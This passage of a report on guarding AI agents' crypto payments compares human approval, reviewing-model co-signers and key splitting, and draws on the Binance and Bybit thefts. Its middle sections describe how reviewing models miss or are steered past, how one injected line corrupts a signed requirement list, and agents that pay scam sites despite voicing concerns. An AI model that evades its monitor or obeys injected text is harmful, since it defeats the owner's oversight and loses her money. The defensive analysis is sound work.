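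Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with automatic review, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. People whose own money is at stake would probably check more carefully. But Anthropic's real users approve 97% of requests too, though most of those are surely harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said fatigue, time pressure and too much information had led them to give up reviewing what their agents had done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking permission.

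People do better when the request contains the right information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
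| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, since the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers only reviewed requests, and every second request was harmful. Someone who approves one legitimate payment after another for months will be less alert.

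Almost a quarter of the harmful requests still got through with the best display, about five times the 5% assumed earlier for the $50,000 wallet. At that rate, if the owner disconnects the agent after three refusals, the attacker's chance of getting at least one payment approved rises from 14% to 56% (1 − 0.758³), again assuming independent decisions. This makes a cap on each payment more important than it first appeared.

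Asking users to write their own rules doesn't automatically help. Yan had 113 people without software jobs supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action approved 40.3% of the seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For example, 61.3% approved a $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 32.4% in the first group.

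Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and the groups weren't assigned fully at random. But the rules clearly achieved little when most of them left the decision for later. An owner whose agent never needs to grant standing permissions should set those permissions to "never".

It may also help to ask the owner of the business for approval less often and cover more in each request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject plans because the work is bad rather than dangerous, but at least they read them. The owner could approve a whole purchase, specifying the seller, the product and a maximum price, and the co-signer could then sign the payments that fit those terms.

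### A second model as reviewer

Fatigue doesn't affect a model's reviews, even after 50 requests. In the experiment with the paid testers, Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, so that instructions hidden in them never reach the reviewer. Including this material made the reviewer worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

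The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of that kind, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with actions designed to get past it, and the reviewer still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

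The same figures are a rough test of Buterin's idea that people and models fail differently. The model allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both approvals would therefore have let through 110 of the dangerous commands, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the model alone. A person who clicks through dozens of requests adds almost nothing to a good model. Someone asked only twice a month could add more, but this experiment can't show how much.

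Hiding what the agent has read from the reviewer makes some payments hard to check. Suppose the owner writes, "Pay the hosting company's invoice." The address to pay is in the invoice, so a reviewer that can't see the invoice can't tell whether the agent has the right one. If the reviewer can see it, it may accept a forged invoice just as the agent did. The recipient list avoids this problem because the address comes from the owner.

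In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a reviewing model relies on falsified text. In their experiments, one AI agent passed a user's requirements to other agents, and an attacker changed a requirement on the way. The reviewer compared the final decision with the changed version. With the model gpt-oss-20b, 83.3% of decisions broke the user's original requirement, the same as without a reviewer. With gemma-4-12b, the reviewer lowered the figure from 100% to 94.4%. It helped much only with Qwen3-8B, lowering the figure from 91.7% to 52.1%. These are small models, and a stronger one might notice more, but a reviewer that has never seen the original requirement can't compare the decision with it.

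If the co-signer uses a different model from the agent, the same trick is less likely to fool both, but the two may also disagree about harmless payments. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on fraudulent sites, and on 105 tasks different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Agents that had voiced a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), compared with 3 of 360 episodes involving credentials, card details or wallet access. One paid a scam site an $8 "activation fee", which a $100 limit would not have blocked. A reviewing model that notices something suspicious should therefore have to refuse or ask the owner, and should not be allowed to dismiss the concern on its own.

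### When the request is wrong before anyone signs it

Chen and colleagues also tested whether digital signatures can stop an attacker from changing the user's instructions. In their system, the first agent reads the user's request and lists the requirements, each with an exact quotation and a condition that software can check. Ordinary code signs the list with a key that no model can access. Other agents then do the work, and code checks both the signature and whether the final decision meets the listed requirements. If it doesn't, the agents can try once to repair the decision before the system stops.

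The system rejected every list that was altered after signing, as the signature's design guaranteed. None of the resulting decisions broke a requirement, but the system took no action in those cases.

Then the attacker added a single line to the material that the first agent read before it wrote the list. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it, or told the agent to leave it out. The code signed the corrupted list, and the later checks enforced it:

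| Model | Decisions that broke a requirement, no attack | With the injected line | With the line and an extra check before signing | Benign requests refused by the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

The extra check looks for words such as "must" in the user's request and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover them. Its high refusal rates overstate the harm. Across the three models, it refused 34 benign requests, of which only five would have led to a correct decision, 16 to a wrong one and 13 to none. With Qwen3-8B, the check usually refused because the model had listed a preference as a requirement.

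The 0% makes the check look more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues wrote the injected lines from three fixed templates and took some of the check's word lists from the same templates. They didn't test an attacker who rephrases the line, and they note that an attacker could get past the check by keeping the original quotation but changing the number in the condition. The tasks were also small artificial puzzles with three settings and two requirements each.

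Signing doesn't help if the hijacked agent writes the rules or summarises the owner's wishes for the co-signer, because the signature only preserves the attacker's version. This finding is sounder, since it follows from how signatures work and held for every model tested. The owner should therefore send her instructions to the co-signer directly from her phone. If a model has to translate them into rules, she should read the rules before the co-signer uses them.

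### How many signers an attacker needs

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines payments that several signers vouch for. In its example, nobody has approved a $100 expense claim, but signers attest that it is approved. An AI agent requests the payment, and the payment software checks the signatures before releasing the money. Each signature must be recent and name the exact claim, action and scope, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval for something else. The signers have separate keys instead of shares of one key, but the software counts their signatures the same way key shares are counted.

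An attacker has to compromise one signer if a single signature is enough, and two under a two-of-two or two-of-three rule. Zhu and colleagues varied the rule and the number of compromised signers, and recorded how often two models requested the payment although the claim was false:

| Signatures required | Compromised signers | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0% / 40% / 40% | 50% / 67% / 73% |
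| Two of two | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0% / 0% / 33% | 50% / 63% / 70% |
| Two of three | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0% / 0% / 3% | 40% / 47% / 73% |

Claude requested no false payments until the attacker had enough signers. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude also acted on only 0.8% of the true claims, so its 3% in the last row doesn't show that the rule worked. Nemotron requested false payments 40% to 50% of the time even with no compromised signers. In a separate experiment with invalid signatures, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick requested the payment in more than half of the cases, but the payment software released none of the payments because its check doesn't depend on the model's decision.

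A further experiment with Llama tested whether false payments would go through. They all did when enough signers were compromised, and none did otherwise. This result is little evidence of Llama's judgement, because the software rejects invalid signatures by design and Llama was the only model to pass a preliminary test that excluded models for being too cautious. In another experiment, Llama acted on 98.3% of false claims that had no signature. All the tasks were artificial, so the study can't show how often such fraud would succeed in practice.

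Splitting a key between an agent and a co-signer forces an attacker to compromise both only if the co-signer verifies the agent's claims independently. The calculation by Zhu and colleagues assumes that an honest signer never vouches for a false claim it hasn't verified. If the co-signer accepts the agent's word that the owner has approved an invoice, this assumption doesn't hold, and an attacker who controls the agent can get a false claim signed without compromising anyone else.

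## What do the Binance and Bybit thefts show?

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and in October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest. The Bybit wallet needed signatures from several people with separate keys, and at least one of the emptied Binance wallets used joint signing. Neither arrangement stopped the theft, most likely because one compromised system determined what everyone signed. An AI agent and its co-signer can fail in the same way, although neither of these wallets belonged to an agent.

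### How the attackers reached Binance's signing service

According to the incident report Binance (2026) published on 3 November, the attackers spent months getting into its engineers' computers. In June an engineer on the team that runs the wallet systems installed a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew his role and who his colleagues were. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview, which ended with a coding test that contained malware.

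Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' machines. One of these, which belonged to the engineer from June, held an access token for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers installed their own program and got into the service that signs transactions for Binance's online wallets. Binance did not explain how the AI tool helped, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*.

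The attackers could now request signatures without going through the normal withdrawal process. The times below come from Binance's report and from Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*, which draws on the blockchain analysis firms TRM Labs and Elliptic.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million, to one address |
| Shortly after 20:10 | Wallets on the Solana and Optimism networks send out 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
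| 20:20 | The Bitcoin wallet sends out 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion. On Ethereum, the attackers activate a standing permission over a wallet known as Binance 14 |
| 20:24 | The attackers use the permission to empty Binance 14 |
| About 23:05 | Wallets on the Avalanche and Polygon networks lose funds |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, becomes final |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the standing permission |

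Binance puts the total stolen at $6.34 billion. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* counts losses on ten blockchains, while Elliptic counts $6.43 billion on eleven. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that also robbed Bybit.

### Did the attackers steal the keys?

Binance said on 30 October that it had found no evidence of leaked private keys, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack May Have Started With One Engineer's Laptop*. By itself, this is weak evidence that no keys leaked, because the theft had begun only about six hours earlier and Binance had good reason to hope it was true.

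Live Trading News' *Binance* quotes TRM Labs' tracing, which found that the attacker got valid signatures from wallets with different key types and signing schemes within about half an hour. TRM thinks the attacker could probably make Binance's signing system sign anything. A protocol flaw like BitForge, which affected joint ECDSA signing, would not have let the attacker sign for the Solana wallet, because Solana uses another kind of signature.

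An attacker who had copied every key from Binance's servers could have made the same transfers, so the tracing doesn't rule out key theft. The standing permission on Binance 14 fits misuse somewhat better. Someone with a copy of the key could have kept signing after Binance shut them out, and would have had less need for a permission that kept working without further signatures. But the permission also let the attackers move dozens of tokens at once. Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* describes it as mainly a convenience, since the attackers emptied another Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, with an ordinary transfer.

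The late losses on Avalanche and Polygon are harder to explain. Those were ordinary transfers too, made almost three hours after the theft began. Either the attackers could still get signatures, or they had held back transfers signed earlier, or they did have the keys to those wallets.

### The standing permission on Ethereum

An ordinary Ethereum account contains no program and acts only when its owner signs a transaction. Since May 2025, EIP-7702 has let owners attach a program to their accounts. The owner signs a short message that identifies the network, the program's address and the account's current serial number, which goes up with every transaction. Anyone can then submit the message, after which the program can act with the account's full authority until the owner signs a replacement. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, calls this persistent delegation.

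The feature is useful for paying several suppliers in one transaction or letting someone else cover the network fees. But the signed message contains no amount or payee, and it can hand over everything in the account.

The attackers attached a program to Binance 14 that accepted commands only from their own wallet. To do this, they needed just one signed authorisation with the account's current serial number, since the network ignores an authorisation with the wrong number. Binance 14 was in constant use, so its number kept changing. The attackers therefore got the signing service to sign 50 authorisations with different numbers and submitted them all in one transaction, which made it likely that at least one would match.

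Three minutes and 24 seconds later, the attackers had taken the account's entire balance. TRM counted 167,464 ether and 63 kinds of token, including 1.615 billion USDT, a digital dollar. The ether and USDT alone were worth about $2 billion, at the roughly $2,200 per ether that TRM's figures imply. The attackers also used Binance 14's control over a separate Binance account to take another 823 million USDC from it.

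Binance suspended withdrawals, but that only stopped its own software from making payments. The attackers could still run their program on Ethereum without another signature from Binance, and any money that arrived in the account later was also at risk.

The companies that issue the digital dollars limited the damage. Within about 40 minutes, Tether froze more than 1.567 billion USDT and Circle froze 800 million USDC. Nobody could freeze the bitcoin and more than 420,000 ether that the attackers ended up with, together worth about $2.4 billion.

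### Did joint signing slow the rescue?

According to Binance's report, the wallet used joint signing, so no single private key was available to cancel the permission at once. The team had to develop a special procedure, which took extra time. The permission was in force for three hours and 50 minutes.

To cancel it, Binance needed one signature on a new authorisation that pointed to an empty address. The attackers had just obtained 50 joint signatures on messages of the same type, so the mathematics of joint signing can't explain hours of delay. More likely, Binance couldn't trust the service that normally brought the shares together. It had shut down its online wallet services, and using the signing service again might have let the attackers back in. Staff could have signed the cancellation on a clean computer if they had kept a whole key in a vault. Instead, they had to find another way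 to use the shares together, and they had apparently never prepared one. This explanation is an inference, since Binance is keeping some technical details confidential.

The delay probably accounted for only a small part of the loss, because Binance 14 was empty within four minutes of the permission taking effect. The last transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, was worth about $6.5 million, or 0.1% of the total. The attackers had submitted it earlier, but the network had not yet processed it, so a faster cancellation might have stopped it and possibly other transfers too.

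An agent's owner could have a worse problem than Binance did. Suppose an agent and a co-signer share a 2-of-2 key to a $50,000 wallet, and the hijacked agent gets the co-signer to sign a permission like this one. The attacker takes what is there and waits for more to arrive. When the owner notices, she tells the co-signer to stop signing, but the permission remains in force. The co-signer needs a partial signature from the agent to cancel it, and the attacker can have the agent refuse. The owner can't move the remaining tokens to a new wallet either, because that takes both shares.

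A 2-of-3 key avoids this, since the owner and the service can cancel the permission without the agent. With a 2-of-2 key, the owner can keep a backup of the agent's share offline and use it on a clean computer to sign with the co-signer. If the co-signer is her phone, the backup should be kept away from it, or a thief could take both. She could also keep a copy of the whole key in a safe. That would be the quickest option in an emergency, but anyone who opened the safe could sign alone.

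Signing a cancellation in advance doesn't help much, because it has to contain the account's current serial number, so the next payment makes it useless. The owner doesn't need any ether in the wallet, since any other account can submit the cancellation and pay the fee. She can rehearse the whole procedure before depositing money by attaching a harmless program and removing it without the agent's help.

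It is better still if the co-signer refuses all standing permissions, including requests to attach a program.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a wallet that it used only occasionally. The wallet was a program on Ethereum, built with software from a company called Safe, and it released funds only when three people signed. Each signer had their own complete key on a hardware device.

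On 21 February 2025, the signers opened Safe's website to approve a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to change the website's code. The page showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their devices. The devices didn't display it in a way that made the difference clear, and all three signed.

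Like the authorisations at Binance, the transaction Bybit's signers approved moved no money by itself. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who could then empty the wallet without any more signatures. Help Net Security puts the loss at $1.5 billion and OpenZeppelin at $1.4 billion.

The difference between the two transactions was easy to miss even in the raw data. NCC Group, a security company that analysed the theft, reproduces an example of what Safe's website sends when a signer approves a transfer of 60,000 ether. Besides the recipient and the amount, the data includes a field called "operation", set to 0, which means an ordinary transaction. The Bybit signers approved a transaction with this field set to 1, which lets another program run with the wallet's own authority.

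Bybit's three signers held separate keys, so an attacker who stole one key or bribed one signer could not have stolen the funds. But all three relied on the same website to see what they were signing, and any additional signers using it would have seen the same false transfer. One signer who decoded the transaction with different software could have stopped the theft.

### Did key splitting fail?

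Joint signing did not stop the attackers from emptying the wallet, even if Binance's keys never leaked.

Binance and Bybit both had several keys or shares but relied on a single system to determine what to sign. This is certain at Bybit, where the three people made their own decisions but based them on the same falsified page. A defect in joint signing is a poor explanation for the two thefts, because the Binance attackers emptied wallets with different signing schemes in the same half hour, and Bybit lost its money without splitting any key.

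At Binance this is only probable, because it isn't clear that the shares were independently controlled. When Binance blames joint signing for the delay, it doesn't say how many shares there were, which machines held them or who could stop those machines from signing. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) describes the key as divided among several parties, but this looks like a general explanation of the technology, not information about Binance.

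If enough share holders had checked each transaction themselves and refused to sign, the attackers couldn't have got a signature. Perhaps all the shares were on machines that the signing service controlled, or separate holders signed whatever the service sent them, or the attackers broke into enough of the holders' systems. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the attacker had not simply used one engineer's permissions, which is consistent with several break-ins. But a single program launched the whole theft through a single service, so it seems more likely that whoever controlled that service controlled every share.

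Binance's signing rules also seem to have been weak. Crypto Valley Journal explains that an exchange's signing system normally checks each request against internal rules before it signs. Strict rules would probably have blocked a $1.47 billion bitcoin transfer made outside the withdrawal process. Binance is reviewing what its signing rules cover and has added controls to its wallet service.

An agent's wallet is easier to protect with rules than an exchange's. An exchange pays out large sums at all hours to customers it has never paid before, so it can't limit itself to a short list of recipients. The small business described earlier allows only USDC payments of up to $2,500 to six suppliers. A co-signer that enforced those rules from outside the compromised systems would have refused the Bybit transaction and every transfer in the Binance theft.

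Few attackers would spend months on fake job interviews to reach one $50,000 wallet, but a company that co-signs for 100,000 such wallets guards $5 billion, nearly as much as Binance lost. If each agent's key share is on its owner's machine, an attacker who takes over the company still has to break into the agents one by one. If the company also hosts the agents, one break-in could empty all the wallets.

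## What does the second party cost in delay, outages and attention?

An automated co-signer usually adds less than a second to a signature, most of it spent sending messages between the two machines. A human co-signer can add anything from half a minute to a whole night. The agent also can't sign while the co-signer is offline, which could raise yearly downtime from about nine hours to more than two days. For a small business, the owner's time may be the largest running cost.

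### Where the time goes

The time for one joint signature is roughly

computation + (number of round trips × time per round trip) + rule checks + human waiting.

A machine that holds the whole key needs almost no time to sign. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reports a median signing time of 20.5 microseconds for ECDSA and 185 microseconds for ML-DSA, a NIST quantum-resistant scheme, at its lowest security level.

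Three sets of measurements show that joint signing takes longer. *SplitKey* (Laud, Pankova and colleagues, 2026) times several two-party schemes, including the RSA scheme behind Smart-ID, on unspecified hardware. *Crossroads* (2026) tests a prototype that manages assets on several blockchains through joint signing by a group. The signers ran on one machine with artificial network delays. *Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with both signers on one Apple M2 computer.

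| Signature | Signers | Network | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 2 | No delay | 30 ms | Laud and colleagues |
| ECDSA | 2 | No delay | 18 ms | Laud and colleagues |
| ECDSA | 3 | No delay | 10 ms | *Crossroads* |
| ECDSA | 3 | 10 ms per round trip | 100 ms | *Crossroads* |
| ECDSA | 3 | 100 ms per round trip | 820 ms | *Crossroads* |
| ML-DSA | 2 | No delay | 0.29–1.5 s | Kondi and colleagues |
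| ML-DSA | 2 | Low latency | 1.5–3.5 s | Laud and colleagues |
| ML-DSA | 2 | 100 ms latency | 4.8–7.5 s | Laud and colleagues |

For ECDSA, the delay depends far more on the distance between signers than on computation. The times in *Crossroads* match eight round trips for three signers, 14 for five and 20 for seven, or 3*n* − 1 for *n* signers. If the pattern holds for two, an agent and a co-signer would need five round trips. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, which is typical between western Europe and the eastern United States, signing would take about half a second. With both machines in the same region, it would take less than a tenth of a second.

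Schnorr signing should be faster. Connolly and colleagues specify two rounds for FROST, which would take about 0.2 seconds over the same distance. This figure is an estimate based on the number of rounds.

ML-DSA is slower partly because many signing attempts fail and the parties have to try again. Trilithium, the ML-DSA scheme by Laud and colleagues, needs 14 round trips per attempt and a third machine to supply random numbers. Laud (2026), in the workshop talk *SplitKey*, put the amount of random data at 55 to 96 mebibytes per attempt, though the machine can send it before the message to be signed exists.

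The *Pebble* times are rough, since each is an average of three successful trials. With a 2-of-3 key, the middle security level took 2.7 seconds and the highest only 1.2, probably because the number of retries varies by chance. The two signers also send each other 2.7 to 5.4 megabytes per signature, so a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would add at least another second. In return, the version that Kondi and colleagues timed can prove which share holders signed, so after a theft the owner of a 2-of-3 wallet could find out whether the service took part.

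Other designs are faster in laboratory tests. One version of the scheme in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* took 17 milliseconds at a threshold of two, on one machine with a laptop processor. An agent that signs contracts or software updates can tolerate any of these delays.

The co-signer's rule checks add little delay. Comparing a decoded payment with a short list of recipients takes well under a millisecond. But looking up a token's price requires another network request, and having a model review the payment may take several seconds.

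For the $40 hosting bill, computation, five round trips and simple rule checks take about half a second. If the co-signer asks the owner and she takes 30 seconds to answer, her response accounts for 98% of the total. The blockchain may take even longer. *Crossroads* treats a transaction as final after 13 seconds on Solana, 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

### Preparing signatures in advance

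Most of the work in joint ECDSA doesn't depend on the message, so the parties can do it while they are idle. NEAR One (2026), a blockchain developer, divides signing into an offline phase, which produces a presignature, and a short online phase. A presignature contains each party's part of the nonce and the results of the difficult multiplications. When a payment arrives, the agent sends it to the co-signer and gets back a partial signature. This takes one round trip instead of five, which reduces the delay from half a second to about a tenth of a second.

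MacKenzie and Reiter describe a design, older than two-party ECDSA, in which a trusted centre prepared the nonce for every signature and divided it among the signers. The centre also had to know the private key, which defeated much of the purpose of splitting it. MacKenzie and Reiter's own protocol needed only four messages and no stored values.

Silence Laboratories, which sells joint-signing software, timed two protocols building a stock of 100,000 presignatures for a 2-of-3 key. On a server with 16 virtual processors, the 2023 protocol by Doerner and colleagues took 5 minutes 16 seconds, and CGGMP21 took 5 hours 11 minutes. That difference matters to an exchange, but an agent that signs 200 times a day would need 500 days to use up the stock, and even CGGMP21 could prepare a day's supply in about 37 seconds.

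A small stock is also safer, because presignatures are nearly as sensitive as key shares. In the ECDSA formula, *s* = *k*⁻¹·(*z* + *r*·*x*), everything except the nonce *k* and the private key *x* is public once the payment is on the blockchain. Anyone who learns *k* can therefore calculate

*x* = (*s*·*k* − *z*)/*r*.

An attacker who controls the agent already has the agent's part of *k*. If they also steal the co-signer's part of a single presignature and get a payment signed with that presignature, they can compute the whole key.

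Using a presignature twice is even worse. It repeats a nonce, so, as in Schnorr signing, anyone could calculate the key from the two public signatures without access to either machine.

Presignatures can be reused by accident. If the co-signer's server crashes and an administrator restores it from last night's backup, the server will list presignatures used today as unused, and an attacker who controls the agent can ask for them again. The co-signer should delete each presignature before sending its reply, keep presignatures out of backups, and discard any it still holds after a restart from an old copy. It should also compute the hash itself, because combining presignatures with hash-only signing allows the forgery that Dfns had to block.

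### Outages

With a 2-of-2 key, both parties have to be working. If the agent is available 99.9% of the time and the co-signer 99.5%, and their failures are independent, signing is possible

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994, or 99.4% of the time.

A year has 8,760 hours. The agent alone would be down for about 9 of them, and the pair is down for about 52.

Failures aren't always independent. If both machines are in the same data centre, one power cut stops both. The overlap in outages slightly reduces total downtime, but having both machines in one place also suggests that one intruder could reach both key shares.

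The company that runs the co-signer can put a copy of its share on a second server. If each server is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only 0.0025% of the time, and total downtime falls back to about 9 hours a year. But a thief then has two places to steal the share from. The servers also need separate stocks of presignatures, or both might use the same one.

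In theory, a network of nodes has fewer outages than a single co-signer. If any five of eight nodes can sign with the agent, and each node is available 99.5% of the time, four or more would be down at once for less than two seconds a year. That figure assumes the nodes fail independently, so it wouldn't hold if a software update broke all eight. Signing also takes longer with more signers. In the *Crossroads* tests at 100 milliseconds per round trip, it took 0.8 seconds with three signers and 2.1 seconds with seven.

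If the agent holds a spare share for use when the co-signer is down, an attacker on the agent's machine can get the whole key, even when there is no outage. With a 2-of-3 key, the user can co-sign from a phone when the service is down, as long as the user is awake.

The length of each outage matters as well as the total hours. Fifty-two one-hour outages are a nuisance, but a single 52-hour outage could make the business miss its payroll. An owner choosing a service should ask about both its average availability and its longest recent outage.

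### Waiting for a person

Suppose the agent makes 200 signatures a day and the co-signer refers 5% of them to the owner. She gets 10 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, they take five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year. At $50 an hour, her time costs about $1,500 a year.

The delay depends mostly on when she is available. If she sleeps eight hours and requests arrive evenly, a third of them arrive while she is asleep and wait four hours on average. Sleep alone therefore adds

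⅓ × 240 minutes = 80 minutes

to the average wait for her approval. If she also looks at her phone only once an hour during the day, the average rises by another 20 minutes.

Few signatures take close to these average times. The other 190 take about half a second each. A request for her approval may take a minute at noon, but one made just after she falls asleep takes eight hours. Waking her would shorten the wait, but tired people are more likely to approve things they shouldn't.

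On Ethereum, one waiting payment can hold up the rest, because the network processes an account's transactions in order of their serial numbers. If the agent gives number 57 to a payment that needs approval, payment 58 can't go through until the owner answers, even if the co-signer has already signed payment 58. The owner should therefore approve the recipient and the amount, and the agent should add the serial number afterwards. The co-signer can check that nothing else has changed.

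A night's delay is fine for monthly bills, because the agent knows the due date and can ask the second party a week ahead. It is also fine for most contracts and software releases, but not for trading, since the price may have moved by morning. An automated co-signer that takes half a second is fast enough for an agent that rebalances savings once a day, but too slow to compete with professional trading software.

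Delay adds up when an agent pays websites for each request. If a task needs 1,000 paid requests one after another, half a second of co-signing delay per request adds more than eight minutes. Presignatures reduce that to less than two minutes. A human can't approve each of these payments individually. A login attempt typically expires within minutes, so it will fail if it needs approval from an owner who is asleep. An automated co-signer can respond in time.

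### Fees, integration and audits

A joint signature looks like any other on the blockchain, so it adds nothing to the transaction fee. *Crossroads* reports that an ordinary transfer on 10 June 2026 cost about 0.9 cents on Ethereum, 35 cents on Bitcoin and 0.03 cents on Solana.

Co-signing also takes few computing resources. In a group of 15 signers handling 20 requests a second, each signer in *Crossroads* used less than 20 megabytes of memory and about 640 kilobytes of network traffic per second. A small rented server can handle that, and a co-signer for one agent needs far less.

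A company's signing service has to charge for staff and security as well. For illustration, at one cent per signature and 200 signatures a day, the business would pay $730 a year, or 1.5% of its $50,000 wallet. At ten cents, it would pay $7,300, and the owner would do better to sign less often or keep the money elsewhere. Even one cent is too much for an agent that pays websites a tenth of a cent at a time. Before signing up, the owner should work out the cost of her expected number of signatures and ask whether the service charges for refused requests, since a hijacked agent could make thousands of them.

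Setting up the system involves more than installing the signing software. Drawing on the wallet company Dfns's experience, Urban (2026) argues in *Deploying MPC in the Wild* that running joint signing takes better system design as well as better cryptography. For an agent, somebody has to write a decoder for each kind of transaction, build an approval screen the agent can't reach, watch for failed signings and install updates. Licences may also cost money, since some schemes are patented. For example, a US patent covers the RSA scheme of Laud and colleagues.

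An independent audit is worth paying for, even if the code comes from a large company. In *Audit-Report Coinbase cb-mpc Library Crypto 12.2024*, Heiderich, Kobeissi and Bleichenbacher (2024) reviewed a joint-signing library from the exchange Coinbase for the security firm Cure53 and found a high-severity weakness in the procedure that replaces key shares. The same procedure lacked a check that its security proof required, the kind of omission that broke Dfns's CGGMP21 code. The library also lacked checks when it created Paillier keys. An audit of a library doesn't cover the decoders and rules that a business adds to it, and each major update needs another review.

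A small business can't sensibly pay for all this to protect $50,000. It should use an existing service that spreads the cost over many customers, and accept that it then depends on that service.

### Asking the owner less often

Batching, budgets and risk tiers all save the owner time, and all give an attacker something in return.

If the owner reviews the day's ten requests in one batch, she might spend two minutes instead of five, but requests that arrive evenly through the day will wait 12 hours on average. Each payment also gets less attention, so an attacker can hide a fraudulent one among nine ordinary ones. The co-signer should list new recipients and unusual amounts first and let her reject one request without rejecting the others.

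On Bitcoin, a single transaction can pay all ten recipients, which saves signatures and fees. An ordinary Ethereum account can do that only with an attached program, which the co-signer should refuse to authorise. On Ethereum, it is safer to approve the payments together but sign each one separately.

The owner might pre-approve a budget of up to $600 a month for the hosting company. The co-signer then signs any payment to that company within the total, so one approval can replace dozens. An attacker who takes over the agent on the first of the month can spend the full $600, but only at that company. The co-signer should track the total spent itself. If the owner instead grants the company a standing permission on the blockchain, payments continue during an outage, but the co-signer can no longer stop them by refusing to sign.

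For tiny, frequent payments, the owner can give the agent the whole key to a second wallet holding $20. The agent can then pay without waiting for the co-signer, and a thief gets at most $20. Refills should come from the main wallet under the co-signer's rules, with a limit of perhaps one a day, because an attacker could otherwise drain the main wallet $20 at a time.

Risk tiers match the amount of checking to the possible loss. The business's signing rules already form three tiers, and a reviewing model could take over part of the owner's:

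| Payment to a listed recipient | Who decides | Usual delay | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50, within $100 a day | The co-signer's rules | Half a second | Spend the daily allowance |
| $50 to $200 | The rules and a reviewing model | A few seconds | Try to fool the model, up to a separate daily limit |
| $200 to $2,500 | The rules and the owner | 30 seconds to a night | Try to fool the owner |
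| Above $2,500 | Nobody, because the co-signer refuses | None | Nothing, unless the owner loosens the rules |

An attacker will aim for the tier with the least checking, so every tier needs its own daily limit.

The right automatic limit depends on how soon the owner would notice an attack. Suppose she raises the allowance from $100 to $500 a day, which cuts her requests from ten a day to three. She saves about 21 hours a year, worth about $1,065 at $50 an hour. An attack that lasts three days could cost her $1,500 instead of $300, so the higher limit is worth it unless the chance of such an attack within a year is above 89%. If she wouldn't notice for 30 days, the extra loss would be $12,000, and the higher limit would be worth it only if the chance were below about 9%. The co-signer could send a daily list of automatic payments to her phone, which would take a few seconds to read and could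 make the higher limit safe enough.

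## What happens when a share is lost, stolen or must be withdrawn?

If an owner becomes suspicious of her agent, she can stop it from signing by telling the co-signer not to respond to its requests. If someone may have copied the agent's share, the agent and co-signer can replace both shares without changing the key. A lost share is harder to handle because every recovery method also gives an attacker another way to gain access.

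### Withdrawing the agent's signing power

Suppose the owner of the small business notices that her agent has been buying gift cards. She tells the co-signer to refuse its requests. The agent's share then can't produce a signature, so she doesn't have to find or delete it. The public key stays the same, so customers can keep paying into the same address.

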